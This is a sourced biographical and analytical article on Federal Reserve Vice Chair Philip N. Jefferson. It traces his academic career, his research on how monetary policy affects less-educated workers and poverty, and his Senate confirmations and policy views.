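# Philip N. Jefferson: from economics professor to Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve

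## Education and career before the Board of Governors, 1979 to 2022

Philip N. Jefferson is an American economist and the Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve. He studied at Vassar College and the University of Virginia, taught at Columbia University and then for more than twenty years at Swarthmore College, and oversaw academics at Davidson College before joining the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in May 2022. He became Vice Chair on September 13, 2023, for a four-year term, according to the Federal Reserve's *Philip N. Jefferson, Vice Chair* (2023), and his term as a governor runs to January 2036. His research covered both monetary policy and poverty, a combination he called unusual before the Senate.

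The Federal Reserve ("the Fed") consists of a Board of Governors in Washington ("the Board") and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The president nominates the Board's seven members, and the Senate confirms them. Congress has set the Fed two goals for monetary policy, maximum employment and stable prices, known as the dual mandate. At Jefferson's confirmation hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Sarah Bloom Raskin, Lisa Denell Cook, and Philip Nathan Jefferson* (2022), committee chairman Sherrod Brown tied the mandate to the Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 and the civil rights movement behind it. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), whose voting members are all the governors and some of the Reserve Bank presidents, pursues the two goals mainly by setting a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When the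 committee raises the target, other borrowing tends to become more expensive, spending and hiring slow, and inflation eases. A cut tends to have the opposite effects. A rate increase that restrains prices can therefore also put some people out of work, and Jefferson spent part of his academic career studying who those people are.

### Kingman Park and Vassar

Jefferson has described his path to economics in a profile by the American Economic Association, *Walter Cronkite Made Me Do it*, and in an essay for Vassar's alumni magazine, *Economic Lessons* (2003).

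Jefferson grew up in Kingman Park, a blue-collar neighborhood in northeast Washington, 25 blocks from the Capitol. According to Davidson College's *Reaching the 'Center of Everything' Without Becoming a Banker* (2022), his father Wade was a social worker for the city government, and in the evening the household had to sit quietly through Walter Cronkite's CBS newscast. In the late 1970s much of the news was about inflation and finance. Jefferson did not want to be a civil servant or a manual laborer, and the bankers on the screen were well dressed, so he settled on banking. A high-school counselor pushed him to apply to Vassar, a liberal arts college in Poughkeepsie, New York, that he had never heard of. He told the American Economic Association that he would otherwise have gone to a commuter state college.

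When Jefferson arrived at Vassar in the fall of 1979, he was struck by the range of family incomes. Incomes in Kingman Park were so similar that a child would hardly notice the differences. He reasoned that the same was probably true where most of his classmates came from, because the American housing market sorts families by income. Inequality was small within each community but large between communities, and at Vassar students from these different communities lived together. His financial-aid package assumed a fixed amount of summer earnings, and if he earned less, his loan grew. So when students chatted about summers and spring breaks, he could say only that he had worked over the summer and was going home for the break.

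Jefferson also argued in the essay that such gaps persist because schooling largely determines a person's job and earnings, which determine where the family can live. The neighborhood then determines which schools the children attend, who their teachers and classmates are, how many advanced courses they take and whether anyone pays for test tutors, and therefore which college they reach. Jefferson did not estimate how strong each link is, and his own path shows that a person can escape the cycle, since one counselor's advice was enough to get him out. He admitted that he felt confused and angry over inequality at Vassar and needed several years after graduation to come to terms with the college.

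Jefferson studied economics at Vassar because the college taught no banking or business and economics seemed close enough. His adviser, the economist Shirley Johnson-Lans, never taught him in class, but she sent him to the London School of Economics for his junior year and then, in the summer of 1982, to the American Economic Association's program for minority students at Yale. There he watched two African American economists, Don Brown and Gerald Jaynes, teach. He had not had an African American economics teacher at Vassar or in London, and he told the association that the experience strengthened his resolve to earn a doctorate. It is also one of his reasons for teaching at predominantly white colleges. He argued that minority students benefit from seeing someone like themselves at the front of the room, but that white students may need to see a minority professor even more, to learn that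 "intelligence comes in all packages".

In the same profile he traced his interest in poverty to his old block, where some children did well and others went to prison. He thought one bad decision on one weekend could make the difference. He argued that job loss and illness happen everywhere, but that recovering from them depends on savings and connections. He gave this account as an established professor looking back. There is no reason to doubt it, but his publications suggest he came to the subject more slowly, since nearly everything he published in the 1990s was about money and finance.

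### Virginia, Columbia and the early posts at the Fed

The dates below come from Jefferson's Swarthmore curriculum vitae of March 2019. He received his BA in economics in May 1983. Although he had not wanted to be a civil servant, he went straight to the Federal Reserve Board in Washington as a research assistant. After two years he left for the University of Virginia, where he earned an MA in 1987 and a PhD in August 1990. His dissertation, "Essays on Money, Financial Intermediation, and Output", dealt with how money, and the banks and other intermediaries that channel savings to borrowers, affect economic output.

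Columbia hired Jefferson as an assistant professor in July 1990. He stayed on its faculty until June 1996 and was a visitor at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1993 to 1995. The National Science Foundation funded a project on drawing statistical conclusions from numbers and qualitative information together, and he applied the idea to monetary policy in a 1998 article. Another article, published in 1997, examined whether money is neutral, meaning that a change in its quantity leaves real output unchanged.

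Jefferson held five posts in the Federal Reserve System before joining the Board of Governors, though the short official biographies give the impression that he had worked there only once, as an economist before he moved to Swarthmore.

| Dates | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 to May 1985 | Research assistant | Board, Fiscal Analysis Section |
| June 1989 to June 1990 | Graduate intern | Board, Monetary and Financial Studies Section |
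| October 1994 | Visiting scholar | Board, Division of Monetary Affairs |
| July 1996 to August 1997 | Economist | Board, Monetary Studies Section |
| September 2003 to April 2004 | Visiting senior economist | Federal Reserve Bank of New York |

When Jefferson took office as a governor in 2022, he had already worked at the Federal Reserve four separate times, for a total of about five years spread over two decades. RePEc's *Philip N. Jefferson*, an entry in a bibliographic database for economics, lists a 1997 working paper from his time as an economist at the Board. The paper is about rules for steering the monetary base (currency plus bank reserves), and he published it in a journal three years later. The biographies slightly overstate his teaching at the University of Virginia. Swarthmore College's *Philip Jefferson* lists it beside Columbia as a place where he taught, but according to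 his CV he was an instructor there for two months, in the summer of 1987, while he was a graduate student.

### Swarthmore, 1997 to 2019

Jefferson told the American Economic Association that moving had become "a habit", and in September 1997 he moved again, to Swarthmore, a liberal arts college near Philadelphia with Quaker roots. He joined as an associate professor, became a full professor in 2005 and took the endowed Centennial Professorship in 2012. He chaired the economics department from July 2015 to June 2018, after a year as acting chair. He taught principles of economics, macroeconomics, monetary economics, a course on poverty and inequality, and econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use to test their theories.

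His research widened at Swarthmore. After seeing a list of hate groups' locations from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a nonprofit that tracks them, he and his colleague Frederic Pryor studied why such groups turn up in some American counties and not in others. Poverty and other local economic conditions did not explain the pattern. Whether a county had belonged to the Confederacy mattered more. With another colleague, Stephen O'Connell, he studied rainfall shocks and growth in Africa. From 2005 on, about fifteen years after his dissertation, he did the work on less-educated workers and poverty for which other economists know him best, and he wrote *Poverty: A Very Short Introduction* in 2018. O'Connell, a friend as well as a coauthor, said while introducing him on a return visit in 2025 that there was no one he would rather have in Jefferson's position at the Fed, according to The Swarthmore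 Phoenix's *Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson Returns to Swarthmore to Discuss Labor Markets* (2025).

In *Liberal Arts Colleges and the Production of PhD Economists*, Jefferson and Magenheim (2015) tried to explain why so many Swarthmore graduates train as or become academic economists. Between 2000 and 2012, 43 graduates earned a PhD in economics. The median was three a year, and at least one had earned the degree every year since 1966. Swarthmore's graduating classes had about 365 students in the early 2010s, so roughly one graduate in a hundred went on to earn an economics PhD.

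The department requires surprisingly little of its majors. They need eight credits, four of them in required courses, and did not need calculus until shortly before the article appeared. Jefferson and his colleague Ellen Magenheim argued that these light requirements help, because they attract students who did not arrive planning to become economists and leave room for a second major. Forty-seven percent of economics majors took a second major, compared with 24 percent of students across the college. Those who add mathematics are the most likely to go on to graduate school.

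About a third of the majors also choose the honors program. They take weekly seminars, usually with twelve or fewer students, and some are at the level of first-year graduate courses. At the end of senior year, examiners from outside the college give them written exams and 45-minute oral exams. Nobody at Swarthmore knows what the examiners will ask, so students prepare for months, largely by quizzing one another. Students can also do research with faculty. Kunhee Kim, an undergraduate in the advanced econometrics seminar, spent a summer and her senior year studying poverty and the business cycle with Jefferson, and the study became a chapter in a handbook he edited.

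Jefferson and Magenheim conceded that they could not run an experiment to determine how much of the outcome was due to the department. Swarthmore attracts very able students, many of them thought to have a parent with an advanced degree, and some would probably have earned doctorates wherever they studied. The two concluded that selection and environment both contribute, which is plausible, but they did not establish how much each matters. Comparing Swarthmore's students with those it admitted who enrolled elsewhere would have come closer to an answer, but they did not do this. Bourne and Grawe (2015), in *How Broad Liberal Arts Training Produces PhD Economists*, credited similar features at Carleton College, another liberal arts college, but gave the same warning about selection and added that the samples are small.

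The pattern extends beyond these two colleges. *The Undergraduate Origins of Ph.D. Economists*, which uses data to 2003, reports that liberal arts colleges made up 18 of the 25 American institutions that sent the largest share of their graduates on to economics doctorates. But selective liberal arts colleges supplied only a little over 10 percent of the new economics PhDs with American first degrees, while universities with their own doctoral programs supplied about 55 percent.

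Jefferson and Magenheim wrote that some students first see graduate study as possible when a professor asks them about it, as Johnson-Lans had asked Jefferson at Vassar. He tried to give others in the profession similar encouragement. He mentored students in the American Economic Association's Pipeline Project from 1998 to 2005, sat on the association's committee on minority economists, and in 2005 was president of the National Economic Association, which promotes the careers of minority economists.

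He also joined Vassar's board of trustees in 2002 and at various times chaired its committees on academic affairs, investor responsibility and technology. From 2008 to 2012 he was an elected member of the Swarthmore Borough Council, where he chaired the finance and pension committees. According to his CV, he was the borough's lead negotiator for its 2010 police contract.

### Davidson, 2019 to 2022

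In May 2019 Davidson College, a liberal arts college in North Carolina, named Jefferson vice president for academic affairs and dean of the faculty, its chief academic officer. He started on August 1 and also held an endowed chair in economics. In Davidson College's *College Names Philip Jefferson Vice President for Academic Affairs* (2019), he said he was drawn to the college by its aim of an inclusive community and its belief in moral courage. A student group that campaigns for academic diversity also interviewed him for the job, and he spoke warmly of its members' questions.

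The pandemic reached the campus in his first year. Jefferson sat on the nine-member team that ran the college's response, with the president, a physician and the heads of other divisions. The college started spring 2021 classes two weeks late, on January 25, and replaced the usual vacation with two midweek breaks to discourage travel (Ball, Clunie and colleagues, *College Announces Spring Semester Plans*). Professors chose between flexible, hybrid and remote teaching, and students could live on campus, off campus or at home.

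The college's other major effort during his tenure was its response to an August 2020 report on its history of race and slavery. The academic affairs division, which he headed, asked every department chair and program director to draw up an anti-racism plan, according to Davidson College's *Post-Commission Initiatives and Progress* (2023). Both efforts were collective, and it is hard to separate Jefferson's own role from that of his office.

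Jefferson left for the Fed after less than three years. He stepped down on May 23, 2022, the day he took the oath as a governor and one day after he helped the class of 2020 celebrate (Pfeifer, 2022, *Jefferson Sworn in by Fed Chair Jerome Powell*). Shelley Rigger, a political scientist and Taiwan specialist, took over his duties as vice president on an interim basis that month and permanently in November (Johnson, 2022, *Shelley Rigger Named College's Chief Academic Officer*).

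## What his research found about poverty, education and unemployment

When the economy speeds up or slows down, some groups of workers gain or lose more than others. Jefferson began studying these differences in *Does Monetary Policy Affect Relative Educational Unemployment Rates?* (2005), where he examined whether an interest rate cut helps less-educated or more-educated workers more. Other economists had disagreed about the answer.

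### Interest-rate surprises and less-educated workers

Arthur Okun argued in 1973 that a boom helps workers at the bottom of the labor market most. Employers who cannot fill their vacancies hire people who are younger, less experienced or without a diploma, and they screen applicants individually instead of relying on credentials. Rebecca Blank restated the case in 2000, and economists call it the high-pressure economy hypothesis. If it is right, the relative unemployment rate (a less-educated group's unemployment rate divided by a more-educated group's) should fall in good times.

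Alan Krueger had suggested the opposite in a 2002 New York Times column. He thought investment in new technology rises and falls with the business cycle, and interest-rate cuts encourage it. If the technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones (skill-biased technological change), a cut meant to end a recession could leave less skilled workers unemployed for longer.

Jefferson put the two views into one small model. Without the control variables, it has three equations:

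- RU = a₀ + a₁A + a₂C
- C = b₀ + b₁P
- A = c₀ + c₁C

RU is the relative unemployment rate, A the pace at which firms adopt new technology, C the strength of the economy and P an unexpected rise in interest rates. On Krueger's view a₁ is positive, and on Okun's a₂ is negative. An unexpected rate rise weakens the economy, so b₁ is negative, and firms adopt more technology in good times, so c₁ is positive. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives the effect of an unexpected rate rise on relative unemployment, b₁(a₁c₁ + a₂). Okun's effect is larger if this is positive, Krueger's is larger if it is negative, and the two cancel out if it is zero.

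To estimate the effect, Jefferson used monthly unemployment rates for Americans aged 25 and over from January 1992 to December 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports these rates for four levels of education, which gives six possible ratios between levels. He measured each monetary policy surprise as the month's average federal funds rate minus the rate implied by futures prices on the last day of the previous month. Isolating surprises matters because businesses may act on an expected rate change long before it happens. He controlled for oil-price shocks and for growth in industrial research and development (R&D), his stand-in for the arrival of new technical ideas. Each regression included twelve monthly lags of the surprises, both controls and the ratio itself.

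| Unemployment ratio | Average, 1992–2003 | Cumulative multiplier (standard error) | p-value for surprises as predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts / college graduates | 3.603 | 4.502 (0.369) | 0.001 |
| High-school graduates / college graduates | 2.015 | 1.344 (0.053) | below 0.001 |
| Some college / college graduates | 1.636 | 1.011 (0.023) | below 0.001 |
| Dropouts / some college | 2.203 | 0.496 (0.193) | 0.198 |
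| High-school graduates / some college | 1.233 | 0.873 (0.049) | 0.207 |
| Dropouts / high-school graduates | 1.785 | −0.529 (0.044) | 0.344 |

Five of the six multipliers are positive, and Jefferson concluded that the high-pressure effect had dominated. The evidence is strongest for the three ratios that involve college graduates. For the other three, including the negative one, he could not reject the hypothesis that past surprises have no predictive power.

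If the federal funds rate averages a quarter of a percentage point more in one month than futures prices implied, the multiplier for dropouts and college graduates gives a cumulative effect of 4.502 × 0.25, or about 1.13. This is the sum of the increases in the ratio of their unemployment rates over all the months that follow, not a lasting increase of 1.13. If the increases were spread evenly over twelve months, the ratio would be about 0.09 above its average of 3.6 for a year and would then return to it. With 2.5 percent of graduates unemployed throughout, the rate among dropouts would be about 9.2 percent during that year instead of 9.0.

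The signs of the estimates are more reliable than their sizes. By definition, the dropout-to-college ratio equals the dropout-to-high-school ratio times the high-school-to-college ratio, so the multipliers for the three should be consistent. Combining Jefferson's estimates for the last two ratios gives roughly 1.3 for the dropout-to-college ratio, but his direct estimate is 4.5. He fitted each equation separately, so the method doesn't force the estimates to agree.

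The sample is also small. He estimated 48 coefficients, for twelve lags of each of four variables, from 144 months of data. The R&D figures are annual, so he interpolated the monthly values. He also tested whether the coefficients were stable over the late 1990s and found that they were not for two of the six ratios, those comparing dropouts with college graduates and with high-school graduates.

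The period also contains only one recession, that of 2001. Jefferson let the average level of each ratio shift after March 2001 and found that all six had fallen, the dropout-to-college ratio by 0.573. He read this as a structural change that moved unemployment toward the better-educated, and cited work by Erica Groshen and Simon Potter on jobs that had moved permanently between industries. He may be right, but under the high-pressure hypothesis these ratios should rise in a recession, and it is hard to tell from one recession whether the fall was a lasting change or evidence against the hypothesis. Later research gives his reading some support. Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland has found that young college graduates' advantage over high-school graduates in finding work is shrinking, according to Business Journal Daily's *Job Advantage for College Grads Shrinks, Economic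 Adviser Says*.

### Employment and poverty in a calmer economy

The American economy became much steadier from about 1984. In *Educational Attainment and the Cyclical Sensitivity of Employment* (2008), Jefferson studied what this meant for workers with different amounts of schooling, using the share of each group that had a job. He found that long-run employment trends shifted after 1977 at most levels of education, and that employment fluctuated more among groups with less schooling. Employment of female high-school dropouts became more volatile over time even as the economy steadied. He also found that skilled and unskilled employment had responded more similarly to the business cycle since 1984.

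The second finding fits Okun's view that less-educated workers gain the most from a boom because they are the most exposed to a slump. The fourth finding limits that view, because the difference in exposure had narrowed. Jefferson thought this was consistent with weaker capital-skill complementarity, the tendency of new equipment to raise demand for skilled workers more than for unskilled ones.

In the same year he turned to studying poverty. Hilary Hoynes, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens had shown in 2006 that growth and unemployment influenced the poverty rate less after the early 1980s, but had not settled why. In *Poverty Volatility And Macroeconomic Quiescence* (2008), Jefferson examined this question using poverty volatility, which is how far a group's poverty rate swings around its long-run trend. He treated it as a rough measure of the risk that a member of the group will become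 poor. He used official annual poverty rates up to 2006, starting in 1959 for the whole population and for female-headed households, and in 1967 for Black families.

For the population as a whole, the typical distance from trend fell by 0.208 percentage points after 1984, a large drop given an average of 0.33 over the whole period. For female-headed households he estimated a fall of 0.112 points (standard error 0.173), and for Black families a rise of 0.099 (standard error 0.219). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

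He also compared the volatility of poverty with that of GDP, which had halved. The ratio rose from 2.157 to 4.911 for Black families, from 1.783 to 3.221 for female-headed households and from 2.189 to 2.829 for everyone. Most of the rise for Black families comes from the fall in GDP volatility. Multiplying their ratios by GDP volatility gives poverty swings of about 3.6 percent around trend before 1984 and 4.1 percent afterward. These figures are approximate because the early data for Black families cover fewer years. They suggest that Black families' poverty became slightly more volatile at most, while the rest of the country enjoyed greater stability.

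Jefferson explained this by splitting the variance of a group's poverty rate in two:

σ²(poverty) = (β + θ)² σ²(GDP) + σ²(group shocks)

Here β is the general effect of the economy on poverty, θ is any additional effect on the particular group, and the last term covers shocks unrelated to GDP. If a group's poverty responds to GDP and GDP becomes steadier, poverty should become steadier too. He saw little sign of this for Black families and female-headed households, and inferred that group-specific shocks had become relatively more important. In this sense, he wrote, "their lives have become noisier". The shocks need not have grown, because shocks of the same size account for a larger share of the changes in poverty when GDP is steadier. He did not identify them.

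There are only 40 annual observations for Black families, 17 of them from before 1984. With a standard error of 0.219, the true change in their poverty volatility could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of about 0.53. Jefferson's data therefore cannot rule out a fall as large as the one for the whole population. The result also depends on the choice of years, because Black families' poverty volatility was about half its full-period level in the 1970s, despite severe recessions, and a third above that level in the 1980s.

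### Poverty as vulnerability

Jefferson edited *The Oxford Handbook of the Economics of Poverty* in 2012 and wrote *Poverty: A Very Short Introduction* (2018) for general readers. The 2018 book centers on the idea of risk from the 2008 paper. He argued that poor people are set apart by their vulnerability when something goes wrong, which depends heavily on the circumstances of their birth: where the family lived, which schools they attended, whether the country was at war, whether they had clean water and whether they were male or female.

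What counts as poverty also varies from place to place. In Swarthmore College's *Economist Philip Jefferson Says to Dismantle Poverty, First Understand its Abounding Causes*, he gave cooking as an example. A family in India that cooks on a smoky wood stove would count as poor, while in the United States a basic electric stove might be a sign of poverty. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, fighting can cut families off from firewood, so they may not eat at all.

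He said there was "no simple fix" for poverty and favored a combination of policies, such as wider access to education and health care. He also criticized unequal pay for women and the lack of public child care. In his view, economic growth helps, but good governance matters most, including the rule of law, property rights and rules against discrimination. This position is broader than the high-pressure hypothesis and gives interest rates a modest role in reducing poverty.

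One Goodreads reviewer gave the book three stars out of five and called it "rather informative but at times dry". Several others found it too technical for an introduction.

Jefferson had given economic conditions an even smaller role in *On The Geography Of Hate* (1999), his paper on hate groups with Frederic Pryor. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Roots of Hate*, 316 of about 3,100 counties had at least one hate group in 1997, and those counties had ordinary divorce rates and income gaps between Black and white residents. Jefferson and Pryor concluded that strict law enforcement would discourage hate groups more than subsidies or social services. By contrast, Medina, Nicolosi and colleagues (2018), using 2014 data in *Geographies of Organized Hate in America*, found more hate groups where poverty was higher and education lower, as Utah Public Radio reported, though the strength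 of the pattern varied by region.

### Later tests of the high-pressure claim

Much more research since 2005 has examined the claim that strong labor markets favor the less educated. In *Okun Revisited*, Aaronson, Daly and colleagues (2019) used American data from 1976 to 2018. The unemployment gap between men with at most a high-school diploma and male college graduates widened by 0.97 points for each percentage point that national unemployment rose above its sustainable level. The same gap among women widened by 0.56 points. Both gaps narrowed when unemployment fell.

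This supports Okun but does not quite confirm Jefferson's result, because he studied ratios of unemployment rates and they studied differences. If a recession raises unemployment from 2.5 to 3.75 percent among college graduates and from 9 to 13.5 percent among dropouts, the difference between the groups grows from 6.5 to 9.75 points, but the ratio stays at 3.6. Unemployment can therefore rise far more among less-educated workers without changing relative unemployment as Jefferson defined it.

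Aaronson and her colleagues also tested a stronger claim, that further tightening helps disadvantaged workers more when the labor market is already tight. Jefferson could not test this with his equations, in which a surprise has the same effect in a boom as in a slump. Aaronson and her colleagues found little support for the claim in the national data on education groups. Among men with at most a high-school diploma, the estimated benefit of each further drop in unemployment was smaller in tight markets, though the difference was not statistically significant. They found stronger evidence for some racial groups, notably Black women.

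Bergman, Born and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusive Monetary Policy*, did find that high-school dropouts benefit more from interest rate cuts when the labor market is tight. They followed 895 local labor markets from 1990 to 2019 and compared how employment in the same industry responded to interest rates in tight and slack markets. After a typical (one-standard-deviation) cut in the federal funds rate, dropouts' employment grew 0.39 percentage points more over two years in tight markets than in slack ones. The difference was 0.91 points for Black workers, but there was little or none for white workers and the more educated.

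The two studies are less at odds than they seem. The country has had only a few periods of very low unemployment, and each was different, while 895 local markets provide far more variation. Bergman and colleagues also looked at dropouts separately, whereas Aaronson and colleagues grouped them with high-school graduates. The local evidence is stronger on whether monetary policy can do more for dropouts when labor markets are tight. But it shows only the difference between tight and slack places, not how much a rate cut raises employment overall.

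*Some Like It Hot* (Hotchkiss and Moore, 2018), on which Jefferson gave comments, examined whether such gains last by following two generations of Americans through several business cycles. Hotchkiss and Moore called a state's economy "hot" when its unemployment was below its long-run level and "cold" when it was above. Disadvantaged workers gained more than others from hot periods, and some of the benefit was still visible two years later. However, people spent only 27 percent of their time in hot economies, and cold spells were more severe. They calculated that the gap between Black and white workers in time spent unemployed fell from 9.14 to 7.84 percentage points in the boom of 2017 to 2019, and projected that it would average 8.37 points once the years to 2025 were included. In the journal version (2022), they concluded that steadying the economy would narrow such gaps better than overstimulating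 it.

Even when less-educated workers gain jobs, their pay may not catch up. Cynthia Doniger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reported in *The Ways the Cookie Crumbles* (2021) that less-educated workers lose their jobs more often, and that their job losses depend more on the business cycle. Her measure of wages covers what an employer expects to pay over the whole employment relationship, because people hired in a recession can earn less for years afterward. In the later version, *Education and the Margins of Cyclical Adjustment in the Labor Market* (2025), she found that graduates' wages on this measure rise and fall strongly with the economy, while those of dropouts do so only moderately. A boom can therefore bring dropouts into work and still raise graduates' pay faster. Aaronson and colleagues likewise found that hourly wage gaps did not narrow as labor markets strengthened,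 although gaps in annual earnings shrank somewhat, perhaps because less-educated people worked more hours.

The unemployment ratios in Jefferson's 2005 paper don't measure inflation, the main drawback of running the economy hot. Alves and Violante (2026), in *Monetary Policy Under Okun's Hypothesis*, estimated the effects on both jobs and inflation with a computer model of the American economy. They compared a Fed that keeps rates lower for longer after a recession with one that follows a conventional inflation target. Earnings in the least-skilled third of the workforce were 17 percent higher under the first policy, and inflation averaged about a third of a percentage point above target. The gains depend partly on the model's assumptions that low-skilled workers are more exposed to recessions and that people lose skills while out of work. Micro-level studies support both assumptions, but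 the model cannot test them independently. Matsa, who favors letting labor markets tighten, told Kellogg Insight for *When Interest Rates Climb, Some Workers Are Left Behind* (2022) that his findings were no reason to hold rates down when inflation is high, as it was that spring.

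## Appointment to the Board and his views on monetary policy

Jefferson joined the Board in May 2022. He holds two appointments, and the Senate voted on each. His term as a governor ends on January 31, 2036. His four-year term as Vice Chair ends on September 7, 2027, according to the Federal Reserve's *Philip N. Jefferson sworn in as Vice Chair* (2023). If the president then picks someone else as Vice Chair, Jefferson can stay on as a governor and keep his vote for another eight years.

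The vice chair ranks second at the Fed and presides over the Board when the chair is away, but has one vote like every other governor. Jefferson also represents the United States abroad, and he discussed this part of the job with students, according to Swarthmore College's *Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip N. Jefferson Returns to Campus*.

### Two Senate confirmations

According to Pfeifer, President Joe Biden nominated Jefferson as a Federal Reserve governor on January 13, 2022. On February 3, with inflation above 7 percent, Jefferson appeared before the Senate Banking Committee with two other nominees, Lisa Cook and Sarah Bloom Raskin. Republicans spent much of the hearing on Raskin, who had written in favor of moving capital away from fossil fuels. Pat Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, criticized Cook and Raskin but called Jefferson "eminently qualified".

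Jefferson gave the same answers on climate as Raskin. When Elizabeth Warren read out four statements by Fed Chair Jerome Powell about climate risks to banks and the economy, all three nominees agreed with every one. Toomey judged Jefferson on his academic credentials, his written work and a private meeting at which Jefferson had said that the Board has "no role in the allocation of capital". Jefferson stood by the remark at the hearing. John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to criticizing him, telling Jefferson and Cook that he disagreed with them on some political matters and warning them both against groupthink.

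Jefferson was careful to say what the Fed could and could not do about inflation. When Robert Menendez asked whether supply bottlenecks were the main cause, Jefferson said they were one of several and that monetary policy could not clear them, but that the Fed still had to bring inflation back to its target. Raphael Warnock asked about companies that put profits ahead of economic stability, and Jefferson answered that industry concentration was a matter for other regulators. When Sherrod Brown asked how the Fed could help low-wage workers recover from the pandemic, Jefferson said it should stick to the dual mandate because, as he told Tina Smith, "long, noninflationary expansions are highly inclusive".

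The committee approved him 24–0 on March 16, the Senate confirmed him 91–7 on May 11, and Powell swore him in on May 23. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, backed him because he had studied how monetary policy affects jobs and poverty. Among his fellow nominees, Raskin withdrew and Cook needed Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote, according to The Bond Buyer.

Biden nominated Jefferson as Vice Chair on May 12, 2023, to replace Lael Brainard, who had left to advise the president. At his hearing on June 21, Jefferson (2023), in *Statement by Philip N. Jefferson*, reminded senators that he had worked in three fields: macroeconomics and monetary economics, poverty and inequality, and applied econometrics. In 2022 he had predicted that this combination would be useful at the Fed, and after a year as a governor he said of the prediction that he could "confirm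 its accuracy". He credited all three fields together but didn't name a decision they had affected.

The hearing drew only modest Republican pushback, according to The Independent's *Biden's 3 Federal Reserve nominees appear likely to win Senate approval*. Some questions were about stricter rules for midsize banks, following stress in the banking system that spring. Jefferson replied that he would always weigh safer banks against the availability of credit, American Banker's *Nominee for Fed's #2 job doesn't take clear stand on tougher regulation* reported. When the Board proposed new capital requirements in July, he reserved judgment on the final version.

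The committee met to vote on July 12, according to Hill Heat's *Nominations of Federal Reserve Nominees Philip Jefferson, Lisa Cook, Adriana Kugler* (2023), and backed him unanimously. On the Senate floor, Brown praised his understanding of how higher prices hurt the least secure Americans. The Senate confirmed him 88 to 10 on September 6, and a week later he was sworn in as the Fed's second Black vice chair.

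The Bond Buyer named ten Republicans who voted against ending debate on the nomination, but did not give their reasons. They were Mike Braun, Josh Hawley, James Lankford, Mike Lee, Cynthia Lummis, Rand Paul, Eric Schmitt, Rick Scott, Dan Sullivan and Tommy Tuberville. Scott had also voted against Jefferson in 2022. Lummis sat on the 24-member committee that approved him that year with no votes against.

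### Inflation and poorer households

The FOMC was raising interest rates quickly when Jefferson arrived. Reuters reported that critics feared the increases would cause a recession and a surge in unemployment, which would hurt low-income households most. Jefferson had reason to take this concern seriously, since he had found in a 2005 paper that unexpected rate increases tend to raise the relative unemployment of less-educated workers.

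In *Opportunity and Inclusive Economic Growth*, a speech at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in November 2022, Jefferson argued that inflation hurts poorer households most. Prices had risen especially fast for food, transportation and shelter, which take up much of a small budget. Poorer families have less in savings to absorb the increases, and they tend to keep what they have in cash or in accounts that pay no interest, so inflation directly erodes its value. He added that disadvantaged groups gain most in the later years of an expansion, and that expansions last only if inflation stays low.

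This explains why the Fed should care about inflation for the sake of the poor, but it doesn't weigh the harm from inflation against the harm from lost jobs. Jefferson did not have to choose between the two. Unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in April 2023, the lowest since 1969, and in June he told senators that inflation had "started to abate". The outcome supports his judgment that the Fed could fight inflation without a surge in unemployment. It is weaker evidence for the policy itself, because the labor market also cooled as more people became available for work, which had little to do with interest rates.

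### The Swarthmore lecture on long expansions

Jefferson made his fullest case for long expansions at Swarthmore on February 5, 2025. In *Do Non-inflationary Economic Expansions Promote Shared Prosperity?* (2025), he compared the labor market at the end of 2019 with the labor market after the pandemic. He looked at unemployment among Black, Hispanic and white workers and by education level, labor force participation among men and women aged 25 to 54, and wage growth in each quarter of the pay scale. The wage data came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which compares the same people's hourly pay twelve months apart.

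After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the American economy grew for 128 months, its longest expansion on record. Unemployment fell from 10 percent in October 2009 to 3.5 percent in September 2019, while inflation stayed slightly below 2 percent. Black unemployment, usually about twice the white rate, and Hispanic unemployment both reached what were then record lows. The unemployment gap between workers without a high-school diploma and college graduates was close to its narrowest in decades.

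Many of these gains came late. Wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers did not pick up until late 2014, about five years into the expansion. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work began to rise only around 2015. If the expansion had ended after five years, low-paid workers would have missed much of the benefit.

The pandemic then pushed unemployment to 14.8 percent in April 2020, and the groups that had gained most before the pandemic generally lost most. They recovered much faster than they had after the previous recession.

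| | Expansion to 2019 | Recovery after April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from highest to lowest unemployment | About 10 years | 3 years |
| Lowest overall unemployment rate | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Lowest Black unemployment rate | About 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Available jobs in excess of available workers | Just over 1 million in late 2019 | Over 6 million at the peak |
| Prices | Inflation slightly below 2% | Inflation outpaced many workers' pay in 2022 |

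Wage growth among low-paid workers peaked at nearly 7.5 percent in 2022. Jefferson cited research by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, who found that the recovery had reversed about a third of the increase since the 1980s in the pay gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Jefferson gave a cautious yes to the question in his title. He said that a long period of growth with low unemployment and stable prices makes widely shared prosperity "more likely", and that minority and less-educated workers gain disproportionately. His figures support the claim about low unemployment better than the claim about stable prices. The recovery after 2020 was short and inflationary, yet Black unemployment fell lower than it had in the long expansion before it, and low pay rose faster. The case for stable prices rests on purchasing power, since inflation erased the benefit of many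 workers' raises in 2022.

He compared only two episodes and acknowledged that every business cycle is different. An unusual wave of retirements during the pandemic, for example, may have opened more jobs to younger workers than a normal expansion would. The Fed also cannot simply choose to have a non-inflationary expansion, because nobody knows that an expansion is non-inflationary until it has run for some time.

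Jefferson relied largely on Okun's high-pressure economy hypothesis to explain why strong labor markets help. He also cited evidence that employers asked for less education and experience in online job advertisements as hiring strengthened between 2010 and 2014. He argued that how long a strong labor market lasts matters too, because people who are caring for relatives or studying take time to return to work. He found some evidence that the gains last for African Americans and women, but did not consider the question settled.

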